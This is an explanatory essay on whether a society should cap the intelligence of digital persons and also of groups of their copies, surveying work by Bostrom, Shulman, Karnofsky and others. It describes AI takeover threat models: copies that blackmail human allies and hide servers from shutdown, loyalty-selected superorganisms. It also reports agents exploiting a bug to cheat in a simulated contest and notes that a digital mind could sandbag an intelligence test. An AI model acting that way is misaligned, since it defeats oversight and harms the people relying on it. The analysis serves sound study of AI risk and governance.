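# Whether to cap the intelligence of digital persons when organisations already exceed any individual

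## Capping digital persons, and the problem that groups pose

A digital person is a mind with the abilities and interests of a person that runs as software. The standard example is an emulated human brain, a program that reproduces one particular brain closely enough to think, want and react as its owner would. The technology is hypothetical, but philosophers, economists and writers on AI discuss it because a society that admitted such people would have to decide whether they may vote, how many there may be and how far they may improve themselves. On self-improvement, there are some security arguments for an individual ceiling, a legal upper limit on the cognitive ability of any one digital person.

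Organisations complicate the case for capping the intelligence of digital persons. Firms, states and research communities already do intellectual work that no single person could do, and the law does not forbid them for that reason. Digital persons could organise too, more easily than anyone alive today. If great intelligence is dangerous enough to justify a limit, it is fair to ask why the law should limit individual minds but not groups of them.

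### Copying, pausing and speeding up

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), the writer Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a simulation of themselves that responds to virtual hunger, virtual weather and a virtual inbox just as they would. He assumes that such a digital person is conscious, has human rights and can do most jobs. Unlike a biological human, a digital person can be subjected to anything a computer can do with a program.

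A copy is a second running instance of a digital person, identical at the moment of copying but able to diverge afterwards. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), point out that exact reproduction is among the most basic features of software. Hardware limits the number of copies, but manufacturers can keep building more of it as long as the new minds earn enough to pay for it. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. A copy also starts as a trained adult, whereas a human needs nine months of gestation and about two decades of upbringing and education to reach that stage.

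Speed also depends on money. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, from which Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds with humanlike capabilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. They cite an estimate from the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would require close to double the spending on hardware, up to speeds well beyond human. Pausing a digital person costs much less than running one, since a paused person is a saved file. Running one slowly falls between the two in cost. Karnofsky describes temporary copies who finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, which is very cheap because they run at a very low speed.

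Cheap copying also changes who the typical worker is. Hanson told Gizmodo that one could start with the human best suited to the job, train a single emulation as a good lawyer, and then make a billion copies. In such an economy, the ordinary digital person would be as sharp as the best humans. A cap set at that level would still allow an entire population just below it.

### The security reason for a ceiling

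A digital person far more intelligent than everyone else might overpower or deceive them, because others might not foresee its plans or detect its lies. Courts, police, rivals and voters keep ambitious people in check, but they depend on someone being able to follow what those people are doing. A digital person's human origin would be little comfort, since humans have often abused power over others. A cap on intelligence would keep every digital person understandable to other people, without requiring the authorities to judge anyone's character first.

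The argument works only if intelligence can go well beyond the human level. Joseph Carlsmith defends this premise in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He traces humanity's control over its environment to abilities such as planning, learning and cooperating, and he judges that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit. But his examples of that control are Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, and no individual built any of them. Human intelligence produced that kind of power through pooling, which here means combining the work of several minds by voting, dividing tasks, sharing results or merging.

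### Proposals that come close

No author appears to have worked out in detail an intelligence cap for individual digital persons. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), observe that hardly anyone has worked even on legal protections for digital people. They warn that some rights could make a takeover easier, and suggest that governments consider banning some designs of mind. Their example, simulating a living person without consent, does not depend on how intelligent the simulation is.

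Roger Dearnaley's essay *3. Uploading* (2023) comes closest to proposing a cap on "uploads", another word for emulated humans. Dearnaley argues that human beings need locks and police, and that uploads would inherit human motives, so nobody should trust them with superhuman capabilities. In his view, even an upload with an IQ of 1,000 would be helpless against one with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. He would either forbid most of the technical advantages of digital life or attach conditions to them, such as loss of mental privacy or close supervision by a trustworthy superintelligent AI. He doubts that people whose IQs differ by more than a factor of two or three could share a society fairly without a still smarter legal system to police them, which is about as close as the discussion comes to a numerical limit. His list of dangerous advantages includes duplication, merging and faster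 running as well as self-improvement, so a reader who accepts the argument already has a reason to consider groups.

Older writing on human enhancement makes parts of the same argument. Blackford (2005), in *Proteus, meet Leviathan*, held that societies have good reason to prevent too large a gap in capability between enhanced and unenhanced people, because it could strain the social contract. He did not specify how large a gap would be too large, and otherwise wanted the law to leave enhancement largely to individual choice. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, worried that smarter people would speed up science, which gives ever more people the means of mass killing. In an earlier statement of the argument, which Harris (2010) quotes in full in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, they count "even single individuals" among those who could harm millions. Harris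 took them to be recommending a halt to cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was ready. They denied this, arguing that the world might need the faster science to find the means of moral enhancement in time.

Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy, in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), proposed holding an artificial general intelligence at or below the level of an average person by restricting resources such as memory, clock speed and electricity. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* includes chip-level controls that would limit how fast a model runs and how many chips may communicate. The limit on communication would constrain teams of programs as well as single ones. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills for a prohibition in the United States and the United Kingdom.

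These rules are hard to apply to persons. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar put forward in the US Congress in September 2026, defines superintelligence to include any AI system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. If an emulated human counted as an AI system, the ban would cover that person merely for being as able as the human original.

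Bostrom and Shulman, two of the authors who have written most about digital minds, lean against a cap. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), they tentatively hold that superintelligent digital minds should come into existence and play a major role in shaping the future. They would instead regulate mass reproduction, which could overwhelm one-person-one-vote democracy and bankrupt a universal basic income, and set early limits on the use of extreme powers of persuasion. The case for capping individual intelligence therefore has to come from arguments about superintelligence, most of which were written with machines in mind.

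### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every field, and distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence, in the wording that Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote, "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many broad fields far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". According to Katja Grace's reading notes on the book, *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a collective improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best on tasks that split into parts its members can do at the same time. Grace adds that a quality superintelligence could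 do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans do work that other animals cannot.

Bostrom deliberately defines collective superintelligence so that today's firms do not qualify. He sets the threshold relative to what minds and organisations could do in the early twenty-first century, because humanity's collective intelligence has grown by very large factors over history. Against a Pleistocene baseline, present-day humanity would already come close to superintelligence. The introductory site AISafety.info applies the distinction to companies. A corporation can perform cognitive tasks far beyond any one human if the tasks can be split into pieces that one person can handle, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute.

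This convention is awkward for anyone designing a cap, because it compares a single mind with a human being but a group with the best existing groups. A firm of digital persons could therefore outperform every individual human by a wide margin without counting as superintelligent. Individuals outside the firm would face the same gap in ability whether or not the firm met the definition.

Bostrom also distinguishes the direct reach of each form of superintelligence, meaning the tasks it can perform itself, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could go on to create. He thinks the forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually produce the others. If he is right, a cap on individual intelligence will hold only as long as the law can stop large groups from designing a mind that exceeds it.

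### The best-member test

To say that a group is smarter than its members, one needs a standard of comparison. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write the condition like this:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ

Here n is the number of members, and fᵢ is what member i produces when working alone on a task. The interaction structure, I, includes who reads whose work and who hands out the tasks. The function g gives the group's result under that structure, and max fᵢ is the best solo result. A group passes the best-member test if its result is better than the best solo result. Suppose three analysts working separately would score 60, 70 and 80 on a forecasting task. A joint forecast that scores 78 would fail the test, even though it beats two of them.

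The comparison requires a single scale for individual and group results, which is easy to find for forecasts but hard to find for statesmanship. Li and colleagues devised their version for AI agents on an open social network, so they also required the group to have no predefined hierarchy or protocol. That requirement must be dropped for firms and states, which work by hierarchy and protocol. They also observe that members who never read one another's work are equivalent to separate individuals, however many and however able they are, and this applies to any group.

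### Ten thousand copies

Suppose a society caps the intelligence of each digital person at the level of its best human expert. A digital person at that cap lawfully makes 10,000 copies of herself, and they all work on one project. It is then unclear what the cap has prevented.

Every individual fᵢ remains within the legal limit. Since the copies begin with identical ability, max fᵢ is what one person at the ceiling can do, so a project that passes the best-member test has produced something beyond the ceiling. The law has not limited the amount of work either. The project does 10,000 years of expert labour in a single year. If the ceiling covers depth of thought but not speed, running each copy a thousand times faster raises that figure to ten million years.

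The copies also get many more attempts at a hard problem. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the decisive idea, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. Fresh copies of one person will tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Karnofsky suggests that digital people could get round this by sending hundreds of copies down different paths, then keeping the most successful and copying that one. Picking the best copy only matches the best solo attempt, so the project would not pass the best-member test by this method alone, but the rest of society would still have to deal with the decisive idea.

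Large numbers can also make deception more effective. Bostrom and Shulman note that people could experiment on exact copies of a digital mind to find its psychological weaknesses and perfect an attack on them. A project that obtained a copy of a judge or a rival could test lies on it until they worked, even if no member of the project exceeded the legal cap on intelligence.

Societies already live with firms that employ more than 10,000 people. But a firm's staff vary in talent, take years to recruit and want different things, whereas these copies all match the best human expert and start with the same aims. They might even be ready to sacrifice themselves for those aims, which would make them what Shulman calls a superorganism, or link their thoughts so closely that it would no longer be clear in law whether they were 10,000 persons or one. The ceiling does rule out a single mind that thinks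 better than the best expert. How much this improves safety depends on whether such a mind could do things that no group of lesser minds could, however large.

A society could cap the intelligence of individual digital persons only, on the view that one superior mind is the special danger and that familiar institutions can manage groups. It could also set a group ceiling, which limits the combined cognitive ability of minds that work together, because a large enough team might overpower or deceive everyone else just as one superior mind might. Or it could cap neither and rely on laws about conduct and power to restrain both dangerous minds and dangerous organisations.

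## The case for capping only individuals

The case for capping individuals but not organisations depends on the claim that a sufficiently intelligent mind could do things that no organisation of lesser minds could. If that is true, the law has a reason to treat the two differently, even though organisations can be dangerous too.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* is the fullest comparison of the two. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, and *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates much of its writing on AI to about 2015 to 2017. Readers usually attribute the comparison to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and Arbital's index credits him with its parent article. The article disputes the slogan that corporations are already superintelligences, which some people use to argue that superintelligent machines would be no more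 dangerous than companies. This gives defenders of an individual cap a premise they need, though the article itself proposes no cap on anyone's intelligence and does not discuss digital persons.

### Airliners and Go

Companies far outperform individuals at work that can be divided among people. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because different people can work on the wings, engines and electronics at the same time. Playing the board game Go can't be divided in this way. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010, before computers could beat the best professionals. The company could have its strongest player choose the moves, but it would probably play little better than that person alone, and it would lose to the world champion. Garry Kasparov's win in a chess game against a worldwide team also suggests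 that a large group can't easily outplay the best individual at such games.

A lot then depends on whether the work that brings power is more like designing aircraft or playing Go. Arbital places corporate strategy closer to Go. Companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their own chief executives. Outsiders can frequently see a better way for a company to pursue its goals. For example, according to a comment on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a company's share price commonly rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or drops a bad policy, even though many investors had recognised the mistake for years.

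The same comment compares a truly superior strategist to a modern chess program. An ordinary player who sees the program make a strange move should assume the move is good. A reply points out that such superiority is relative, so an organisation might have it over some people and not others. This is a problem for the individual ceiling, because a team of experts at the legal limit might seem to an ordinary biological human much as the chess program seems to an ordinary player.

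Size does not make a company think faster. In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace uses the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee can react as quickly as any other human, but the organisation's own intelligence went into the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months or years to develop.

Companies also do little to improve their own thinking. Most of it happens in their employees' brains, which they cannot redesign. Arbital notes that very few have even set up internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on future events, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* rates organisations more highly, partly because it counts their information technology as part of them. It also reports an objection from Luke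 Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, that organisations are less versatile than human beings. The employees of a company of digital persons would be software, so the company could try to improve them directly unless the law prevented it.

### How much a team adds to its best ideas

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how a company could combine its employees' intelligence. One way is to specialise, as when a rocket company employs separate experts on engines, aerodynamics and electronics. No single person could match all of them, but on each part of the rocket the team is only about as good as its specialist.

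Another way is for everyone to suggest an idea and for the company to use the best one. In Miles's model, the quality of a person's ideas follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, centred on 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If the ideas are independent, the expected quality of the best is:

E[best of n] = 100 + 20mₙ

Here n is the number of people, and mₙ is the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. mₙ is about 2.5 for 100 people, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million, so the best idea scores about 150, 165 and 197. Miles's own simulation gives lower figures, about 125 for 100 people and 135 for 1,000, but the returns diminish in the same way. Even with a million people, the best idea is slightly less than twice as good as one person's average idea, and it still came from a single human.

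Miles thinks this model overstates what companies can do, because people tend to have similar ideas and someone has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but the move more or less won the game. A Go-playing company would almost certainly have rejected that move if an employee had suggested it. Miles accepts that judging an idea is often easier than having one. For example, anyone can see that a rocket has exploded, although finding a design flaw that way is expensive.

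Both difficulties would affect digital persons. Copies of one expert would tend to have the same ideas, and whoever chose among them would be subject to the same ceiling. But in the model, much also depends on where the ceiling is. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. That is plausible, but a digital research team could consist of ten thousand minds as able as Einstein's if the ceiling allowed them.

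### The advantages of a single machine mind

Arbital contrasts the company with a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Four of the AI's advantages matter most for a cap on intelligence. It could complete each step of a long chain of reasoning sooner. It could run as one very large brain whose parts exchange information quickly, whereas employees have to explain themselves to one another in words. It could add perfectly cooperative copies of itself whenever it obtained more computing power, and it could redesign its own algorithms.

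The table compares a human company with digital persons under a law that caps their quality of thought but not their speed or numbers.

| Advantage | Human company | Digital persons below a ceiling on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | No faster than its members | Available with faster hardware |
| One large brain with high internal bandwidth | Unavailable | Forbidden above the ceiling, but linked minds might come close |
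| Coordinated copies | Unavailable, since employees differ in ability and aims | Largely available, since copies start out identical |
| Redesign of its own algorithms | Very limited | Available up to the ceiling |

### From quality to a ceiling

A defender of the individual ceiling can argue that adding members lets an organisation do more work and cover more subjects, but not think much better than its best member. On this view, an organisation's plans have to make sense to its members, who are no cleverer than the best people outside it, so a regulator or rival of similar ability has a reasonable chance of working out what it intends. Arbital similarly argues that because companies consist of humans, other humans can generally imagine what they might do, except where a company's researchers know secret facts about a field. A mind of much higher quality, however, could use tactics that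 no human had ever thought of.

If adding more minds cannot raise the quality of thought, a cap on individual intelligence removes a danger that organisations do not already pose. A cap on groups would add less safety, since humans could still understand a large team's strategies, and it would deprive society of things that only large organisations can build, such as airliners. This is the best argument for capping only individuals, because it explains why the law should treat one brilliant mind more strictly than a large and powerful firm.

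The weakest premise in the case for capping only individuals is that greater numbers cannot make up for lower quality. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes three cases in which they did. In one, a model generated synthetic training data from a small collection of documents and learned more from it than it could from the documents directly. In another, a model improved its own initial training without any new human data. In the third, an AI system designed learning algorithms by searching through more possibilities than human researchers could. The work calls this "brute force" and leaves open whether an AI can surpass its creators in a deeper sense. For security, though, it matters little whether a better algorithm came from insight or from an enormous search.

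The history of science gives some support to the premise. Phil Goetz, commenting on *Superintelligence 5*, counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much, which would mean total output had hardly changed. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One commenter who had worked on graphene recalled that the first prize-winning measurements were fairly simple but each later experiment had to be much more complicated. If problems get harder over time, we cannot tell from these figures how much extra scientists contribute. Goetz himself blamed poor organisation, which a team of digital persons might be able to fix.

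A comment on the article by AISafety.info goes further, arguing that a sufficiently clever organisation of human-level minds could reproduce the workings of a greater mind. In principle this is right. People with pencils and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, including one that thinks better than they do, but far too slowly for it to matter. The claim that more minds cannot make up for less capable ones therefore rests partly on how slowly humans work and communicate, and digital persons need not be slow at either.

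### Speed and copies below the ceiling

Yudkowsky's later work makes the problem clearer. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, describes machines that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, copy themselves and trade experiences, before considering any improvement in the quality of their thought. It adds that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. Its historical example is the Spanish conquistadors, who gained power over other peoples without having different brains.

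The supplement also estimates how fast humanlike thought could be. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor switches in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, it could think 10,000 times faster than a human. This illustrates what physics allows and is not a forecast for brain emulation, which might require far more computation. At that speed, a digital person would experience a year in about 53 minutes. A two-month lead over rivals who thought at human speed would give the digital person more than 1,600 years of thinking time.

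This undermines the Go example. A company of humans cannot give its best player more thinking time than the clock allows, but a digital player running 10,000 times faster could do more than a year of thinking in an hour of play. That player would still be below the ceiling on quality, but would probably beat opponents who were stronger given equal thinking time. Grace notes in *Superintelligence 5* that a fast mind can do nearly anything a comparable group can, without having to divide the task or take time to communicate. The main exception she sees is that groups often combine different knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could also try varied approaches in turn.

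Speed also widens the exception for secret knowledge. A fast team could do centuries of unpublished research in the time its regulators took to read last year's reports. Even if its members were no cleverer than the regulators, the regulators would be unable to predict its plans because they would not know what it had discovered.

Copying raises a different problem. Human employees have to compress what they know into words, which their colleagues then have to reconstruct. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that identical AI systems running on the same kind of hardware could instead share the raw signals from which they learn, such as averaged updates to their internal settings. What one instance learned could then improve all of them. It is unclear whether emulated brains could do the same, since their connections would begin to diverge as soon as they had different experiences. If they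 could, a team of copies would have some of the internal bandwidth that Arbital attributes to one large brain, without any member exceeding the ceiling.

The case for capping only individuals can withstand the problem of speed if the law caps their speed as well. For example, if a digital person could run at no more than twice human speed, a two-month lead would be worth at most four months of thought. This would still limit only individuals, and it would restore much of the comparison with human companies. A speed cap might also be easier to enforce than a ceiling on quality. An inspector with access to the hardware could compare the time simulated in an emulated brain with the time on the clock, whereas a digital person could deliberately do badly on an intelligence test. This measure would work less well for a redesigned mind that achieved more with each step. The cap would also sacrifice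 large benefits, because faster thinking would speed up medical research as readily as a plot.

A rule against sharing thoughts or memories directly could keep a team from working as one large brain. Its members would have to communicate in words, as employees do now.

Neither rule deals with the number or loyalty of copies. Ten thousand copies working at human speed and talking to one another in ordinary language would still lack the divided interests of a human workforce. Arbital observes that even tobacco companies consist of people who would refuse some plans, such as one that would destroy the employees themselves. Copies who shared a single aim might not refuse. A defender of the individual ceiling would have to accept that risk or limit how many copies may work together, which is already a form of group ceiling.

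## The case for capping groups as well

There are two separate arguments for capping groups. The first is that enough minds of human ability might together do whatever people fear from a single superior mind. The second is Carl Shulman's argument that copies of one person could form groups far more united than any firm or army today.

### How many minds make a superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, by Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence by comparison with organisations. Under this definition, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts, roughly the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem. It must also finish about ten times sooner. The hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, because with better tools they might build a superintelligence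 and give it the problem. The system must outperform them at virtually every task that matters to humans, so a program that excels only at Go does not qualify.

Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence sets the same bar for one mind as for many, unlike Bostrom's definitions. They chose such a high bar partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a collective begins. They allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of separately running copies of a program.

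The amount of work in a project of this kind is easy to calculate:

person-years = N × s × t

Person-years of work are the number of workers multiplied by their speed relative to a human and by the number of calendar years they work. Taking 30,000 as an example of "tens of thousands", human experts working for ten years do 30,000 × 1 × 10 = 300,000 person-years of work. If 30,000 copies of a digital expert run at ten times human speed, they do the same amount in one year (30,000 × 10 × 1 = 300,000), although no copy is cleverer than the original.

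A cap on speed would not prevent this. If no digital person could run at more than twice human speed, 150,000 copies would do the same work in the same year. The project would not cost much more, because doubling a mind's speed takes close to double the hardware. Either 30,000 fast copies or 150,000 slower ones would need about as much hardware as 300,000 minds running at human speed.

Equal amounts of work need not bring equal results, though. A research field of 30,000 people contains many specialities and approaches, whereas copies of one expert start with the same training and the same blind spots. Fast copies also have to wait for chemical reactions and for apparatus to be built. A speed cap does make a difference when each step depends on the one before. Copies at twice human speed would need five years for a chain of reasoning that takes a human ten, however many copies there were.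 Similarly, Sotala (2012) writes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that extra processors may not finish a job much sooner, but they allow a computer to solve a larger problem or treat it in more detail.

Genewein and colleagues consider groups one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new methods and self-improvement. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level programs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's hardware would allow, would fall short of superintelligence. By human level they mean the level of the median person. A cap on individuals would probably permit copies of the best human expert, which would start well above that level.

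They consider the possibility that AI systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones, which might keep every individual program near human level. Even then, they think, large groups might take AI as a whole well beyond that level. A legal cap on individuals would impose the same kind of limit by law, and groups could get past it in the same way.

They suggest that programs could form a group agent, which forms judgments and pursues goals as a unit and may have goals its members do not share. Their example is a fully automated corporation. Its members might divide a problem according to what each does best, or trade services in a market that directs the work without anyone planning it. Copies of one program could also organise more centrally than people can. Information in a human company passes through layers of managers because the chief executive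 has no time to talk to everyone, whereas a digital chief executive might talk to every employee.

Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to doing many things at once and to having members with different skills. They do not know how far a group of near-identical programs could make up for its lack of variety, so how much such groups would gain is uncertain. They are more confident about how fast a group could grow. An operator might multiply its artificial researchers about twentyfold within hours by giving them priority over other computing jobs, or within weeks by installing new hardware. A team well below a legal size limit could therefore far exceed it before the next inspection.

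### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues that numbers alone could let AI systems take over. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he assumes that a system able to do any job a human could do from a computer arrives around 2036, and that developing it takes far more computing power than running it. In his example, training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power that went into training could then run the system for

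10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

That would be enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. This workforce would be more than 1,000 times the size of Intel's or Google's, more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, and equal to between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and grow into the billions. They could persuade or blackmail human allies into renting property for them, keep their servers there, safe from anyone trying to switch them off, and develop weapons there. Karnofsky thinks we should worry about them as much as we would about a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

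Karnofsky's figures do not carry over to emulated brains. The developer of an AI system has an enormous stock of computers left over from training, but a brain emulation starts from a scan and needs no training of that kind. It might also take much more computation to run. Sotala cites an estimate of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second for an upload thinking at human speed. Karnofsky's 10³⁰ operations would run such an upload for about 32,000 years at the low end of that range, but for only a little over a day at the high end.

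The 300,000 person-year project would therefore need about ten times Karnofsky's budget if emulation were cheap, and about 100 million times if it were expensive. Stealing computing power would not help much either. Sotala calculates that a digital mind as good at hijacking computers as the best malware of 2012 could run about 12,000 copies of itself, assuming each copy needs only 10¹³ operations per second. By the estimate for uploads, the whole stolen network could not run even one emulated brain at human speed. While emulation remained that expensive, digital persons could not outnumber anyone, and a group ceiling would have little effect.

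Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies would work together against humanity, and leaves the reasons for other essays. There is now some evidence on this from AI agents. Genewein and colleagues report that groups of agents with an automated scoring system have regularly coordinated on unplanned solutions when the usual methods failed, sometimes through channels nobody had meant to provide. In a simulated mathematics conference, one agent discovered a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick soon spread to other agents, but several denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Groups of programs can evidently cooperate in misconduct without being told to, though not always unanimously.

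The number of copies may also be a poor guide to the danger. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, finds his conclusion plausible but doubts that it requires so many copies. If far fewer would do, a group ceiling would have to be very low to help. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, told Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran one to three AIs in a million copies, about ten minds would get to decide almost everything. On this view, we should worry more about how few sets of values direct the copies than about how many copies there are.

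Limiting the number of AIs could also be dangerous. Karnofsky considers a society that deliberately runs few AIs and leaves most of its computers free for other work. A single AI that escaped could then multiply with little competition for server space. He borrows Shulman's phrase for this, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A group ceiling would create the same danger unless the authorities also knew what was running on the spare computers.

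None of these authors proposes a group ceiling. Genewein and colleagues treat regulation mainly as something that might slow AI progress down. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) lists Karnofsky's four remedies: research on giving AI systems the right goals, standards and monitoring for dangerous capabilities, successful AI companies that put safety first, and better information security. A supporter of the group ceiling has to argue that if numbers are dangerous, the law should limit them.

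### How copies could become a superorganism

A large population of uploads would not necessarily act together. Sotala draws on Mancur Olson's 1965 work on why large groups often fail to achieve even goals that all their members share. If everyone will benefit from the result, each member does best by leaving the work to others. Uploads might cooperate no better than people do now, in which case copying could harm them by pushing their wages down to the cost of their hardware. But if they did cooperate, even poorly paid uploads could pool their earnings and control a large share of the world's wealth.

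In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) explains how copies could learn to cooperate that well, even sacrificing themselves for a superorganism's shared aims, and why competition would favour those who did. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general and compared such groups to the social insects.

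People work much better at some times than at others because they get tired, distracted or bored, and they do no work while asleep. An operator could begin by saving a digital worker's state regularly and finding out when the worker was at their best. For a short job, the operator would start a copy from the best saved state, let it do the job, then delete it and give its hardware to a fresh copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. For a longer job, the worker would first learn what it required. The operator would then save a new state, and copies of it would do the job in short pieces.

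A group could also run experiments on education, teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, using the best performers as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. It could alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. An individual ceiling would restrict this process, because no template could lawfully exceed the limit. But once its members had reached the ceiling, the group could still select them for patience, diligence or obedience.

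For security, loyalty is the most important quality to select for. Testers could put copies of a saved state through long psychological examinations and staged situations, and observe the software directly as it ran. Their findings would apply to every fresh copy, since all start from the same saved state, whereas a human army has to vet each recruit separately.

Even a loyal copy might change its mind after enough new experiences. Members of a superorganism would therefore consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values had diverged, and a new copy of the tested state would replace each one. The group could staff an entire bureaucracy or army this way, with no member serving for long.

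Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would allow them to agree to this, and an employer would need only one suitable volunteer. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, not identity as such. Someone who accepts his view might think that being replaced by last night's copy is no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Other people might agree for the sake of a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could continue her life's projects.

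Shulman's method may not need deletion either. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a slow virtual retirement, which would also take copies out of service before their loyalties shifted. A law against deleting digital persons would make the method more expensive but would not end it.

In a perfectly competitive market where copying has pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, a group with even a modest productivity advantage could outbid everyone else for computers, and workers who look after their own interests could no longer afford to run. Superorganisms would also find it easier to profit from their inventions. A firm that developed a better worker would have to prevent unlicensed copying, which would be very tempting because labour would be such a large part of business costs. Members of a superorganism, by contrast, would limit their own reproduction because they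 would want the group to succeed.

A government could ban such groups, but Shulman doubts that a national ban would last. He thinks economies of emulations might double within weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon have overwhelming wealth and military power. Other countries would have to drop their bans or risk domination by it.

### A war with 90 per cent losses

Shulman illustrates the military danger with two powers, one populated by superorganisms and the other by individuals who care about their own survival. Either power could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. The self-concerned individuals would therefore face a nine-in-ten chance of death if they attacked, while the superorganisms would regard their losses as no worse than the deletion and replacement that happen every day, since they could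 use the spoils of war to build new hardware and fill it with copies.

Recovery might not take long. A population reduced to a tenth of its size needs about 3.3 doublings (log₂10) to recover. If it could double every three weeks, that would take about ten weeks. The destruction would presumably slow its growth, but even a population that took a year to double would recover in less than four years.

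Deterrence works largely because people on each side fear losses on this scale. A superorganism might not fear them, even if none of its members could think better than a human, so a cap on individual intelligence would do nothing to prevent such a war. A rival could still threaten a loss the group did care about, such as that of all its hardware and saved states, but a digital population can keep backups in many places.

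The same unity could help keep the peace. Shulman suggests rival powers could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, whose minds would regularly return to an earlier saved state so that neither side could use them to gather military secrets. Copies of one trusted saved state could enforce a liberal constitution without their values drifting, but he warns that they could just as well maintain an appalling and permanent totalitarianism.

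### Hanson's reply

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Robin Hanson agreed that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but he did not think shared values would do much to achieve it. Minds that want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly, as when two rescuers trying to save a drowning swimmer get in each other's way.

Hanson pointed out that successful organisms and organisations tend to share values strongly on a small scale and much less on a large one. The parts of a single brain have more closely aligned values than the members of a species, as do a firm's employees compared with the citizens of a nation. He suspected that Shulman was thinking of values as a small file that every part of a large system could store using almost no resources. But it may be impossible to separate a mind's values from the rest of it in this way. Copies that adapt to different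 circumstances may change what they want along with what they know, and finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of work.

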